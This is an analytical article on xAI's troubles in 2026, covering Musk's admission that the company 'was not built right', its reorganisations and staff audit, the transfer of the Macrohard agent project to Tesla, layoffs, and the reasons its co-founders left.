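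Musk's priorities had shifted. In February he said that Macrohard would probably become xAI's most important project, and he predicted that most of the world's AI computing would go into making and understanding video in real time. An engineer at the same meeting described coding as one of the company's highest priorities. On 11 March, the day before the post, Musk was late for the Abundance Summit, a conference run by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, because of what he called a "giant sort of all-hands on coding". He told the audience that Grok was "currently behind in coding", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk says xAI missed talented candidates* (2026). However, he did not say that xAI had been wrong to spend its first years on other things.

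The technological reading has the least support in Musk's own words. In the same conversation at the summit, he said that Grok was "doing pretty well" and was the best model by some measures, such as forecasting. He called the newest version, Grok 4.20, "really, really good", according to the machine-made transcript in Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026). He also expected xAI to catch up in coding by the middle of the year. He made these remarks on Wednesday, so he is unlikely to have meant on Thursday that the model had to be replaced.

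Some xAI employees worried about the quality of Grok's training data, according to a Financial Times report cited by Futurism. xAI had also rebuilt important software before. At the February meeting, an engineer said that xAI's software broke down at about 30,000 chips as the team prepared to train Grok 3 on 100,000, and that the engineers had to rewrite nearly half of it. In each training step, which took about five seconds, every chip processes its share of the data, and the chips combine their results before any of them begins the next step. A single faulty chip or network switch can therefore hold up all the others. If each chip failed on average once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one about every 26 minutes. But the engineer described the rewrite as a problem the team had already solved, and nothing connects it to Musk's post a month later.

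Musk's later remarks are consistent with this ranking but add little about causes. In August, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, and Musk spoke to Cursor's staff for the first time. He told them that xAI had "fallen behind" while Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets, according to Gizmodo's *Not 'Used to Losing'*. Gizmodo was summarising a report by The Information, which relied on five unnamed insiders.

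At a staff meeting that SpaceX posted online on 11 August, Musk said SpaceX would train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including its employees' work. According to *'It will inherit your thoughts'* (Hong, 2026), he reasoned that SpaceX employs some of the world's strongest engineers and that their knowledge could make Grok more capable. The plan implies that Grok needed better training data, as xAI's own staff had reportedly thought in March.

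Musk may have said so little in March partly for legal reasons. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and at the summit he declined to discuss its plans for data centres in orbit because the company was in its "quiet period", when securities rules restrict what it can say. He did not give that as a reason for leaving the xAI post unexplained, but anything he added about faults at a SpaceX subsidiary would have interested investors.

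### Statements Musk did not make

Some reports explained the remark with claims about technology. MarketMinute's *Musk's xAI Pivot* (2026) says Musk admitted that xAI's original infrastructure was fundamentally flawed, that it had reached a "talent plateau" and that its hiring was "screwed up". It also says he linked the rebuild to Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025. None of this appears in either of Musk's posts. The claim about infrastructure also contradicts his boast in February that xAI could bring AI computing online faster than anyone else. He was still confident in August, when, according to Hong, he compared SpaceX's engineers building data centres to the New York Yankees playing a children's baseball team.

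Basenor's *Is xAI Really 7 Months Behind?* (2026), an article on a Tesla accessory company's website, quoted Musk correctly but then paraphrased him as describing "a complete architectural rebuild". In AI, a model's architecture is the design of its neural network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. A reader would conclude that xAI was redesigning Grok from scratch, which Musk had not said.

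The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* reported that Musk had declared a rebuild "for at least the second time". It gave no date for the first. The most likely candidate is the February reorganisation, but Musk presented that as the normal result of growth.

Even Reuters seems to have attributed another speaker's words to Musk. Babu and Hu quote him as telling recruits that xAI is "not an easy place to work", but the transcript of the meeting attributes that line to an unnamed presenter. The presenter goes on to say that coming to xAI was the opportunity of a lifetime, which sounds like an employee rather than the company's founder.

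When an X user asked the chatbot Grok what Musk was talking about, it replied that xAI's original "setup and structure weren't optimal" and that the team was rebuilding its processes and its links with Tesla and SpaceX. The answer, which CleanTechnica printed, is plausible, but Grok had no more access to Musk's intentions than any other reader of the post, and its answer should not be taken as a statement by xAI.

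### Did the same thing happen at Tesla?

Musk did not say which part of Tesla's history he had in mind. The closest match in personnel is 2007 and 2008, when Tesla's two original founders left and Musk became chief executive. One of them, Martin Eberhard, sued Musk in 2009, partly over who could claim to have founded Tesla, and the settlement let five people, including Eberhard and Musk, call themselves co-founders. Tesla was also reworking its first car, the Roadster, in 2008, replacing an unreliable two-speed gearbox with a single-speed one. So Tesla changed its leaders and part of its technology at about the same time, when it was close to bankruptcy.

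Other people had run Tesla day to day before Musk took over, though, so calling the early company badly built meant criticising them. Musk had led xAI from the start, so if it was not built right, he was the person most responsible.

Musk may instead have been thinking of the Model 3, the cheaper car that Tesla struggled to mass-produce in 2017 and 2018. According to CleanTechnica, Tesla had tried to automate too much, and Musk admitted long afterwards that it had come within two weeks of running out of money. It recovered with the help of an assembly line in a tent. Tesla was rebuilding a production line for a car that people already wanted to buy, and managers could see every week whether output was rising. Training a better AI model, by contrast, is a research problem, and a company may spend months on it before learning whether a new approach works. The Model 3 crisis also had little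 to do with Tesla's founders, who had left about a decade earlier.

Tesla's self-driving software is closer to xAI's line of work and a less encouraging precedent. CleanTechnica reported that Tesla decided its approach was wrong and rewrote the software almost from scratch, then did much the same again. Tesla had aimed to offer driverless taxis to about half the American population by the end of 2025. In March 2026, Electrek counted one car giving limited rides in Austin without a human supervisor. Both sites are harsh critics of Musk, but Tesla missed its target by a wide margin regardless of their opinion of him.

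The comparison therefore holds best for the change of leadership in 2007 and 2008, though Musk chose it knowing how Tesla's story ended.

### The review of rejected candidates

In the apology post, Musk said that he and Baris Akis were "going through the company interview history and reaching back out to promising candidates". That history would include people xAI had interviewed and turned down, but not those who had never got an interview, to whom Musk had also apologised. To find them, he and Akis would have had to search the much larger set of old applications. Several outlets assumed they were doing so, but Musk did not say that.

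Akis is a venture capitalist who also recruits for xAI. He co-founded the investment firm Human Capital and is its president. He studied computer science at Stanford and began raising money for his funds as an undergraduate. According to a profile on VCBeast, a venture capital website, he has personally advised more than 500 software engineers on their careers and finds many of his investments through them. That network would be useful to a company short of engineers. His exact position at xAI is unclear, since Business Insider described him as working on the "talent engineering" team, whereas CleanTechnica called him head of talent.

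xAI had a connection to Human Capital before this. Amanda Scales, who had worked in recruitment there, later recruited for xAI, left to help lead Musk's cost-cutting programme in the US government and returned in April 2025, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *Amanda Scales, a Musk hire who helped lead DOGE*.

xAI had also begun to change its recruiting five months before the apology. In October 2025 it advertised for a "talent engineer" in Palo Alto, California, at $120,000 to $240,000 a year plus shares, according to the listing, xAI's *Talent Engineer* (2025). Business Chief's *Inside CEO Elon Musk's New Elite Unit of Talent at xAI* described the team as new and handpicked. Musk evidently thought recruitment needed special attention well before most of the co-founders had gone.

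The review is an admission that xAI turned away people it should have hired. Every selective employer does this, so the admission alone does not prove that xAI's hiring was unusually bad. If 1,000 strong engineers applied and xAI correctly recognised 80% of them, it would still have rejected 200. Musk gave no figures, so there is no way to tell whether xAI did better or worse than its rivals.

xAI's preference for small teams probably contributed. At the February meeting, an engineer said that only about 15 people had worked on pretraining at the time of Grok 3, perhaps seven of them on the training system itself, and offered this as a reason to join. A company with such small teams has to refuse many good applicants. It also has few people to take over when senior staff leave, as they did in early 2026. Another presenter urged employees to search their phone books and LinkedIn contacts for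 candidates. Recruiting through friends and former colleagues can be quick, but it tends to miss good people whom nobody on the staff knows.

Gizmodo suggested a less flattering explanation, that xAI had run out of first choices and was turning to people it had passed over. The timing fits, because Musk had announced in February that xAI was "hiring aggressively", and the company had since lost several other senior people. Both explanations could be true. xAI may have rejected good engineers in earlier years and gone back to them only when it badly needed staff.

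Musk did not say how many people he and Akis would contact, and none of the coverage names anyone who joined as a result. Milich and Ginsberg, the best-known recruits of that month, did not come from the review, which Musk announced after their hiring was public.

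## How was xAI reorganised, and who was laid off?

Managers from SpaceX and Tesla audited xAI's staff to decide whom to dismiss, while Musk and Baris Akis looked for people the company should have hired. The audit came between two reorganisations. Musk divided xAI into four teams in February 2026, and three of their four leaders had left by the end of March. In April a SpaceX executive became president and drew up a different structure. No source gives the number of people who lost their jobs in the audit. xAI's largest known layoff was in September 2025, when it cut at least 500 of the workers who labelled data for Grok.

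### Summer and autumn 2025

xAI's management was already changing quickly in the summer of 2025. Its finance chief, Mike Liberatore, joined in April and left in late July, as Estrada (2025) reported, citing a Wall Street Journal article based on anonymous sources. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, left about two weeks later.

The cuts also reached the data annotators, who rate Grok's answers and label content to make the model more accurate and consistent. On the night of Friday 12 September, xAI emailed employees that it was shrinking its team of "generalist AI tutors". It laid off at least 500 people, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), citing Business Insider.

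The following Monday the team's new head, Diego Pasini, told the remaining annotators that they could "breathe a sigh of relief". He promised 10% raises and said the team would grow tenfold. Several workers told Business Insider that he also said xAI planned no further cuts. A few hours later, xAI laid off more than a hundred of them, bringing the total to more than 600 in three days.

Pasini's promise of growth may still have been sincere. xAI was recruiting better-paid staff at the same time, according to Particle.news' *Musk Imposes 48-Hour One-Page Reports on xAI Employees During Company Turbulence*, so it may have been replacing generalists with specialists. But his assurance about job cuts proved wrong within hours, which suggests that he either did not know about the next round or misled his staff.

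Musk also began checking everyone else's work. In an internal email seen by CNN, xAI told all staff to hand in one page listing what they had done in the past four weeks and what they planned to do in the next four. In the audit six months later, outsiders examined employees' work directly.

### Four teams in February 2026

Musk presented the next reorganisation at the February staff meeting, just after Yuhuai Wu and Jimmy Ba had resigned. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates the meeting to Wednesday 11 February, but according to BusinessGhana's *xAI lays out interplanetary ambitions in public all hands*, it was on Tuesday night and xAI published the video on Wednesday. Tuesday fits better with reports that Toby Pohlen, who left on 26 February, spent 16 days in his new job.

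xAI organised its teams around its products. According to The Star's *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026), Aman Madaan would lead work on Grok's main model and voice features. Manuel Kroiss would run coding models and machine learning infrastructure, the systems xAI uses to train its models. Guodong Zhang would lead Imagine, the image and video generator, and Pohlen would lead Macrohard. Three of these four leaders were co-founders, so the new structure depended on a group whose members were already leaving.

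Musk said xAI had grown large enough to need a structure that was "more effective at this scale", a phrase quoted in Briefly's *3 takeaways from Elon Musk's xAI all-hands*. He also told the staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration".

Musk said the reorganisation had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions*. BusinessGhana took this to mean that he was describing the recent departures as layoffs. Fortune (2026) thought he was playing down a brain drain by presenting it as part of a plan. Wu, however, had written that he resigned.

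Musk did not say whom he meant, and both sides had reasons to describe the exits as their own decision. Some of the departures were layoffs, though. Business Insider later reported that xAI had cut parts of the Imagine and Macrohard teams early in the year.

### The audit

Musk brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla to audit xAI, and they dismissed several employees whose work they considered inadequate, according to Babu's summary, *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (2026). The Financial Times revealed the audit on 13 March, the day after Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right". Ars Technica republished the article as *Staff complain that xAI is flailing because of constant upheaval*.

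Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure* reports that executives and engineers from the two companies reviewed individual employees' work and the quality of their projects. They focused on xAI's training data, which they considered one cause of the company's delay in coding tools. None of the coverage names the auditors, describes the standard they applied or reports whether employees could appeal.

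Three articles summarising the report give very different impressions of the size of the layoffs. Babu wrote of "several employees" and Il Sole 24 Ore of "some", while Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up*, described a round of sweeping layoffs. None of the three gives a number, so "sweeping" is not evidence of a larger cut.

Zhang's case shows how hard it was to tell who was responsible for what. According to Babu, Zhang told colleagues he was leaving after Musk blamed him for problems with the coding product and relieved him of his main duties. But under the February plan, Kroiss ran coding and Zhang ran Imagine.

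Business Insider calls Zhang the leader of Grok Code, which suggests one way to reconcile these accounts. He may have run the coding product before February, or kept some responsibility for it afterwards. Il Sole 24 Ore, however, calls him head of pretraining, which was Kroiss's job. Reporters with inside sources could not agree on who ran coding, so outside auditors may also have had trouble assigning blame.

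People from a rocket company and a carmaker could assess some of xAI's work. An experienced software engineer can tell whether code is reliable, whether a data set is full of duplicates or errors, and whether expensive chips are idle. Research is harder to judge because good experiments often fail. A researcher who has spent three months ruling out a promising idea may have little to show a visiting manager, even though the result could save the company from wasting a much larger training run.

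The auditors' reported criticism of the training data is one of the safer claims to rely on. Some of xAI's own employees had the same worry, so it was probably more than an outsider's misunderstanding.

Musk had also used engineers from Tesla and SpaceX for the layoffs at Twitter in 2022, when he was trying to cut costs. The audit at xAI looks more like an attempt to replace people, because recruiters were offering jobs to previously rejected candidates at the same time, often on better financial terms than before. But xAI also risked losing employees it wanted to keep, since staff were already complaining about morale and burnout.

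### Macrohard

Musk announced Macrohard in August 2025, reasoning that because companies like Microsoft make no physical hardware, it should be possible "to simulate them entirely with AI". The immediate goal was to build an AI office worker. Macrohard became one of xAI's core projects, along with Grok Code and Imagine, but it had several leaders in its first months and was hard to scale up, according to Business Insider's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls*.

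Two of Macrohard's leaders left in February 2026. Pohlen then took over and left 16 days later. Nearly two dozen xAI engineers had said on X or LinkedIn that they worked on Macrohard. By 11 March most of them had left the company or moved to other teams, more than a dozen of them in the previous month. These figures show that the team had largely dissolved, but they are not a count of layoffs because they do not separate resignations, dismissals and transfers.

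Macrohard had also stopped collecting training data. More than 600 outside contractors had been gathering it until February, according to Choo of the South Korean site DigitalToday, who drew on Business Insider's article. According to an internal memo, the model had several defects and xAI needed to change how it collected the data. xAI expected to resume in two to four weeks, but the work was still suspended in the week of 11 March. Molla noted in *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters* that the project also appeared to be under a hiring freeze.

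On 11 March, within hours of Business Insider's article that day, Musk responded on X that Macrohard was a joint project of xAI and Tesla and part of the agreement under which Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI. He also called it Digital Optimus, after Tesla's humanoid robot.

Tesla already had an AI agent project called Digital Optimus. Knobloch reported in *Macrohard* that xAI had told employees it would transfer part of Macrohard's work, and some of its computing capacity, to Tesla's Autopilot team, which Ashok Elluswamy leads. This was a large change for a project that Musk had said in February would probably become xAI's most important. Most of the xAI engineers who had worked on Macrohard were no longer there, although Musk's post made the change sound like a partnership.

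#### How the Tesla version works

The new team also changed the technical approach. Most AI agents that operate a computer work from screenshots:

1. The software takes a picture of the screen.
2. A model examines the picture and chooses an action, such as clicking a button.
3. The software carries out the action and takes another picture.

Macrohard had used this method. Digital Optimus instead continuously processes the last five seconds of screen video, along with mouse and keyboard input, and reacts as it goes. Tesla's driver-assistance software handles video from a car's cameras in a similar way.

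Musk divided the work between two systems. Grok, the "thinking part", interprets the task and gives directions. Digital Optimus, the "instinctive part", moves the mouse and types. Digital Optimus runs on AI4, a Tesla car chip that costs about $650, according to Choo. Grok runs on far more expensive Nvidia hardware, which the combined system would use sparingly.

The possible saving is easy to see in a simplified example. Suppose a task takes *n* actions, and the agent has to consult the large model only *k* times. If each use of the large model costs *L* and each use of the small one costs *S*, then:

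Large model for every action: *nL*

Two-part system: *kL* + *nS*

With 200 actions, ten consultations and a small model that costs a hundredth as much to use, the second design costs 12*L* instead of 200*L*, a saving of 94%. These numbers are only an illustration, as Musk published no costs. The saving shrinks if the small model often clicks the wrong thing between consultations, because Grok then has to be consulted more often and *k* rises.

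There is less reason to use real-time video for office work than for driving, because a car has to react to a pedestrian within a fraction of a second, while work in a spreadsheet has no such time limit. Video does help with moving menus, pages that are still loading, and actions such as dragging an object across the screen. In March, it was still unclear whether these benefits justified processing so much video.

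Tesla's longer-term plan was to run Digital Optimus on parked cars and on several million dedicated units at its Supercharger stations. Choo put the power available at those stations at about 7 gigawatts, or seven times the capacity of Colossus. That comparison overstates the power available for computing, because computers could use only what wasn't needed to charge cars. The project's target date was September or October 2026.

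#### Objections from Tesla's shareholders

Moving Macrohard to Tesla created a legal difficulty for Musk. Tesla shareholders were already suing him, claiming he had breached his duty to Tesla by founding xAI and had diverted AI staff and resources to it. In September 2024 he had said that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI". Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026) said the announcement directly contradicted that statement.

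The contradiction is weaker than Electrek suggests, because a company's needs can change in 18 months and a joint project is not necessarily a licence. But the arrangement helps the shareholders' argument. If Tesla's engineers could take over one of xAI's core projects, the two companies were doing closely related work, and it is reasonable to ask why Musk built xAI outside Tesla.

SpaceX did not drop Macrohard after the move, and its later registration statement for the share sale still included the project.

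### New management in April

Musk's four-team structure lasted about eight weeks. In the April memo, Michael Nicolls, the Starlink executive who had become xAI's president, wrote that xAI was "clearly behind" its competitors, and he changed the company's leaders and how it divided its work.

| Team in February | Leader in February | Leader's position by 8 April | Who had the work in April |
|---|---|---|---|
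| Grok chat and voice | Aman Madaan | In charge of "model factory and tooling" | Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg |
| Coding and machine learning infrastructure | Manuel Kroiss | Left in late March | Beibin Li (later training stages for Grok Code); Daniel Dueri (computing infrastructure) |
| Imagine | Guodong Zhang | Left by 12 March | Milich and Ginsberg (product); Xuhui Jia and Yukun Zhu (model training) |
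| Macrohard | Toby Pohlen | Left on 26 February | Partly Tesla's Autopilot team; Business Insider names no leader at xAI |

The February teams had each worked on a product, but Nicolls organised most of xAI by stage of development: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the product and running the computers. Madaan, the only February team leader still at xAI, now looked after the tools and data pipelines that the other teams used. Aditya Gupta took over post-training, including reinforcement learning.

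A team that controls everything behind one product can make decisions quickly, but several such teams may solve the same problem separately. Teams organised by stage can share data and tools, but a product that needs changes at every stage then depends on several managers cooperating. Nicolls made an exception for coding, which kept its own leader for later training, in line with the priority Musk had given it.

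SpaceX people took some of the most important technical jobs at xAI. Dueri was SpaceX's director of software engineering. Matt Monson, director of Starlink software, took charge of data, the area the auditors had criticised most. No source names the outside managers who inspected xAI in March, so it is unclear whether they were the ones running it in April.

Nicolls was especially blunt about computing. He called the training performance of xAI's chips "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months. Business Insider quotes no figure, but engineers usually measure this as utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Training a standard model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. If a company has *C* chips, each with a maximum speed of *P* operations a second, and uses a share *u* of that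 speed, the training time is roughly:

time = 6*ND* / (*u* × *C* × *P*)

Doubling the utilisation, *u*, halves the time, just as doubling the number of chips would. A cluster of 200,000 chips at 20% utilisation does the same amount of useful work as 100,000 of the same chips at 40%. xAI had built its data centres faster than almost anyone, but by Nicolls's account it was wasting much of their capacity. The problem suited the new managers because fixing it is largely software engineering and progress is easy to measure.

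The day after Business Insider reported on the memo, news came that finance chief Anthony Armstrong had left. Reuters' *CFO Anthony Armstrong leaves xAI, the Information reports* (2026) attributed the news to two people familiar with the matter. xAI had appointed Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley banker who had advised Musk on the purchase of Twitter, in October. He held the job for about six months, compared with about three for Liberatore.

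Armstrong's exit may have had more to do with the merger than with xAI's performance. Since February he had reported to Bret Johnsen, the finance chief of the combined company. A subsidiary needs its own finance chief less once its parent handles fundraising and prepares the accounts for investors. Wayt (2026), in *SpaceX and xAI*, gives no reason for Armstrong's departure.

### How many people left?

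Business Insider reported that xAI had lost "dozens" of employees between February and early April. The latest cuts included several members of the recruiting team, even though Musk had just promised to hire aggressively. He may have blamed the recruiters for the good candidates xAI had missed, or wanted his new talent engineering team to do their work.

The Information reported in May that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on the Grok models had left since SpaceX bought xAI, not counting the co-founders. Meta and Thinking Machines had hired some of them. The article appeared around 14 May, when Ashraf (2026) summarised it in *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit*. The figure covers more than three months and combines layoffs, firings and resignations. It overlaps with Business Insider's "dozens", so adding the two would count some people twice.

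Fifty people were only about 4% of xAI's staff at the time of the purchase, but its research teams were so small that the loss would have hurt far more than the percentage suggests. Seven co-founders also left after the purchase, which brings the total number of departures to at least 58.

By The Information's count, slightly more than 50 people had left the Grok model teams by mid-May for any reason, so the auditors probably dismissed dozens of them at most, and perhaps far fewer. They may also have dismissed people elsewhere in the company, whom this count would not include. Imagine, which had already lost some staff early in the year, later lost around 60 more people within a week, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

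## Why did the co-founders leave?

No single cause explains all eleven exits, and the causes of six are unknown. Only Igor Babuschkin and Greg Yang publicly gave a specific reason for leaving. The explanations for why Kyle Kosic, Jimmy Ba and Guodong Zhang left come from press reports, and Zhang's is the only case with direct evidence that Musk pushed a co-founder out.

| Co-founder | Best-supported explanation | Evidence |
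|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Job at a rival | His move to OpenAI; no stated reason |
| Christian Szegedy | Not known | None |
| Igor Babuschkin | Starting his own venture | Own statement |
| Greg Yang | Illness | Own statement |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Not known | Own post, which hints at an interest in small teams |
| Jimmy Ba | Dispute over model performance (tentative) | Financial Times report, which Ba has not confirmed |
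| Toby Pohlen | Not known | Own post, which gives no reason |
| Guodong Zhang | Pushed out | Two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times |
| Zihang Dai | Not known | Press reports of his exit, which give no reason |
| Manuel Kroiss | Not known | Press reports of his exit, which give no reason |
| Ross Nordeen | Not known | Sudden loss of access to xAI's systems, which fits either a dismissal or a resignation |

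### Did Musk push them out?

Musk says the turnover was part of a plan. According to Babu and Hu, he told staff in February that a growing company will "naturally" have some people who suit its early stages better. This is a reasonable explanation for a company that had grown from a dozen people to about 1,200 in under three years. A researcher who does excellent work in a group of fifteen may be unhappy running a department, or bad at it.

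Other reporting gives the account some support. The week before Wu and Ba resigned, Theo Wayt of The Information wrote that Musk was dissatisfied with Grok's progress. Wayt expected other senior people to follow them, and five more co-founders left within seven weeks.

But Musk named nobody, and his remark fits someone he dismissed just as well as someone who got bored and resigned. A plan might explain the departures of Wu and Ba, who had left by the time he described it, but it is a poor explanation for those of Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen. He put those three in charge of new teams at the same meeting, which was strange if he already thought of them as early-stage people.

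TechCrunch was more suspicious. It wrote that Musk's comments "seem designed to control the narrative" (quoted in Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI*), and pointed out that several engineers had followed the co-founders out and that at least three were starting something together. This is weak evidence that they chose to leave, because people who lose their jobs at the same time also start companies together.

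There is better evidence for why Zhang left. Two people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that Musk had blamed him for the coding product's problems and taken away his main duties, according to The Sun Daily's *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters* (2026).

The Chinese-language profile *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (量子位, 2026) reports that Zhang had developed coding models with Kroiss before the February reorganisation. This may be why Musk still held him responsible for them in March. Zhang may have technically resigned, but the demotion gave him little reason to stay.

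The Sun Daily's headline refers to "founders", and its opening says Musk pushed out more than one. But the article says only that Dai had reportedly left earlier that week, without giving a reason or saying that Musk dismissed him. Dai may have lost his job along with Zhang, or he may have chosen to go when a close colleague did. The two later started a company together, which is consistent with either explanation.

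### Long hours and repeated upheaval

The most detailed account of working conditions from a named source comes from Vahid Kazemi, who worked briefly on xAI's multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text. In NBC News' *Musk addresses wave of departures from xAI*, Kazemi said that he had worked around 12 hours a day, including weekends and holidays, and that "the working hours are crazy".

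Not everyone who left complained. Shayan Salehian, who had spent more than seven years at Twitter, X and xAI, wrote approvingly that working closely with Musk had taught him "obsessive attention to detail" and "maniacal urgency". But he was writing a public farewell, whereas Kazemi was answering a reporter's questions.

Unnamed employees mostly agreed with Kazemi. According to The Sun Daily's summary, researchers were leaving because of burnout from Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands or because rivals had made them better offers. Staff also complained that the constant upheaval was damaging morale and holding the company back. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up* reported that insiders blamed both burnout and Musk's management style. A former employee told The Verge, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

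These accounts are consistent enough to make it credible that many people at xAI were exhausted. But they don't mention any particular co-founder, and long hours alone cannot explain why so many left in early 2026. Most of the co-founders had put up with the hours for two and a half years. Burnout builds up over time, so some may have reached their limit, but it would be a coincidence for seven people to reach it in the same two months.

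The upheaval fits the dates of the departures better. Between early February and late March, xAI got a new owner, a new team structure and an audit by outside managers. The departures also caused more upheaval. When a team leader left, someone else had to take over, often in the middle of a project, and the remaining staff had another reason to consider leaving. Pohlen's 16 days in charge of Macrohard are an example. By March, even people inside xAI would have struggled to separate the causes of the exits from their effects.

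### Disputes over performance and direction

Ba's exit is the only one by a co-founder that a news report links to a dispute over Grok's performance. The Financial Times reported that he resigned after tensions in the technical team over demands to improve xAI's models, according to Daily Sabah's *Exodus grows as 2 co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign*. Ba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

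This is the weakest of the five explanations in the table. "Followed" means only that the tensions came before Ba's resignation, not that they caused it, and some tension over performance is normal in a company trying to overtake OpenAI. The explanation is still plausible because Ba led research, so demands for better models would have fallen largely to him. His warm farewell doesn't rule out a dispute, as he had good reasons to leave on friendly terms.

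Disagreements at the top of xAI date back to at least September 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported friction between some executives and Musk's closest advisers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The executives were unhappy with how the company was managed and worried about its finances. The Financial Times reported that some employees also complained of unrealistic expectations about technical progress. The financial worries are a poor explanation for the 2026 exits, because most came after SpaceX bought xAI and eased its need for cash.

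Two former employees, both speaking anonymously, described a different frustration to The Verge. One said that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and had never released anything clearly a big step beyond its rivals. The other said that copying what OpenAI had done a year earlier "is not how you beat OpenAI", and that the company took almost no risks on untried ideas.

Kazemi made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring". That complaint covers the whole industry, so it explains why a researcher would want to start something new but not why xAI lost more founders than other labs. Catching up was a sensible aim for a company that started years after OpenAI, but it might have disappointed a researcher who joined to "understand the true nature of the universe", as xAI's launch page put it.

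Some of the complaints were about xAI's products. The first former employee said that many colleagues were disillusioned by the attention given to sexual content in Grok and by what they saw as a disregard for safety. Musk was frustrated that xAI's "companions", chatbot characters that users talk to for company, were used less than he had hoped, according to a Financial Times report cited by Nolan.

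It is less clear that such products displaced research. During the same months Musk was demanding better models and faster progress in coding, which suggests he was still interested in the technology. The more likely problem is that xAI was trying to do too much at once. The same former employee said that leaders disagreed about which features should come first, that infighting sometimes stalled the work, and that many release decisions were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk.

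### How the purchase affected founders' shares

SpaceX's purchase of xAI gave founders some financial reasons to leave and others to stay. An imaginary founder with one million xAI shares shows how this works:

1. Start-ups rarely let founders keep all their shares from the first day. The shares *vest*, which means that the founder earns them by staying, commonly over four years. A founder who leaves keeps the vested shares and normally gives up the rest. With *N* shares vesting evenly over 48 months, the number earned after *t* months is *N* × *t*/48. By mid-February 2026, 31 months after xAI's launch, the imaginary founder would have earned about 646,000 shares.
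2. The merger exchanged xAI shares for SpaceX shares. At the merger price of $75.46 for an xAI share, the founder's vested shares were worth $48.7 million and the unvested ones $26.7 million.
3. A buyer usually replaces unvested shares with its own and keeps the old timetable. Some contracts speed up vesting when a company changes hands. Others do so only if the buyer also dismisses the holder soon afterwards, which gives an unhappy founder a reason to wait for dismissal instead of resigning.
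4. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and a stock market listing creates buyers for them. Existing shareholders typically have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell.

This founder would have vested about another $1.6 million in shares for each month spent at xAI. But leaving would not have meant missing the listing, because the founder could still have sold the vested shares later.

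SpaceX's amended registration statement restricted sales of all existing shares for at least 180 days after the prospectus, though some could be sold earlier. Employees therefore could not avoid the wait by leaving, and former employees were not obviously worse off than current ones. SpaceX had also bought back $522 million of its common stock in 2025 from eligible current and former employees, which let some holders sell before any listing.

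The merger did not make shareholders much richer, since the filing shows that $75.46 was the price investors had paid in xAI's last funding round. The cash option may have mattered more. *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says* (Wang, 2026) reports that it was open to "some xAI executives", while the filing uses the broader term "eligible service provider". A co-founder who qualified could have taken the cash in early February, and Wu and Ba resigned a week later.

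None of the coverage says that either of them took cash. Nor does it report how many shares any co-founder held, when those shares vested or whether the merger made them vest sooner. The filing describes a clause that made all the warrants xAI had issued to a customer, or rights to buy shares at a set price, vest at once because of the merger, but this is not evidence that the founders had a similar clause.

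Kazemi suggested another way in which the merger may have encouraged people to leave. He told NBC News that many employees had realised xAI was no longer the high-growth company they had expected, since a small AI lab can grow much faster than "a trillion-dollar space company". The arithmetic supports him. Suppose xAI's value doubled from $250 billion to $500 billion:

Shares in xAI alone: $250 billion → $500 billion, a gain of 100%

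Shares in the combined company: $1.25 trillion → $1.5 trillion, a gain of 20%

After the merger, xAI's staff therefore stood to gain much less if their own work succeeded, though they were also better protected if it failed. Kazemi resigned a week before SpaceX announced the merger, so he was describing what he thought had motivated others. Kosic, Szegedy, Babuschkin and Yang had also left by then. The merger may have contributed to the departures of the seven co-founders who left afterwards, but it came so close to the reorganisation and the new pressure over coding that the dates cannot show which mattered more.

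The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* states that several former employees were using money from the merger to start companies, including Nuraline, which builds AI infrastructure. Its source, The Verge, had said only that employees with shares "ostensibly" had more money to fund their own ideas. Most of that wealth was in SpaceX shares, which were still hard to sell in February.

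### Rival employers and new companies

Good AI researchers had plenty of choices in 2026. The Information reported that Meta hired some of the people who left the Grok teams. Meta had reportedly made offers of up to $300 million over four years.

Even an offer that large might not have tempted a co-founder on financial grounds alone. On the four-year schedule described above, a co-founder who began with about four million xAI shares, only about 0.12% of the company, would have earned as much each month by staying. Any co-founder with a larger holding would have given up more than Meta was offering, at least until the shares finished vesting in mid-2027. The co-founders' actual holdings are unknown, so this is only a guide, but high salaries probably tempted ordinary employees more, since they tend to own much less.

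The co-founders' next moves support this. Only Kosic is known to have gone straight to a rival lab, while four others founded new companies.

Babuschkin's plan to start an investment fund was at least part of the reason he left, since he announced the fund the same day. The evidence suggests that the three founders of Epochal, the forecasting start-up, did not leave in March to start it. They built its first product in 90 days, according to 量子位, which means they started around late August, five months after Kroiss left xAI, though they may have discussed the idea earlier.

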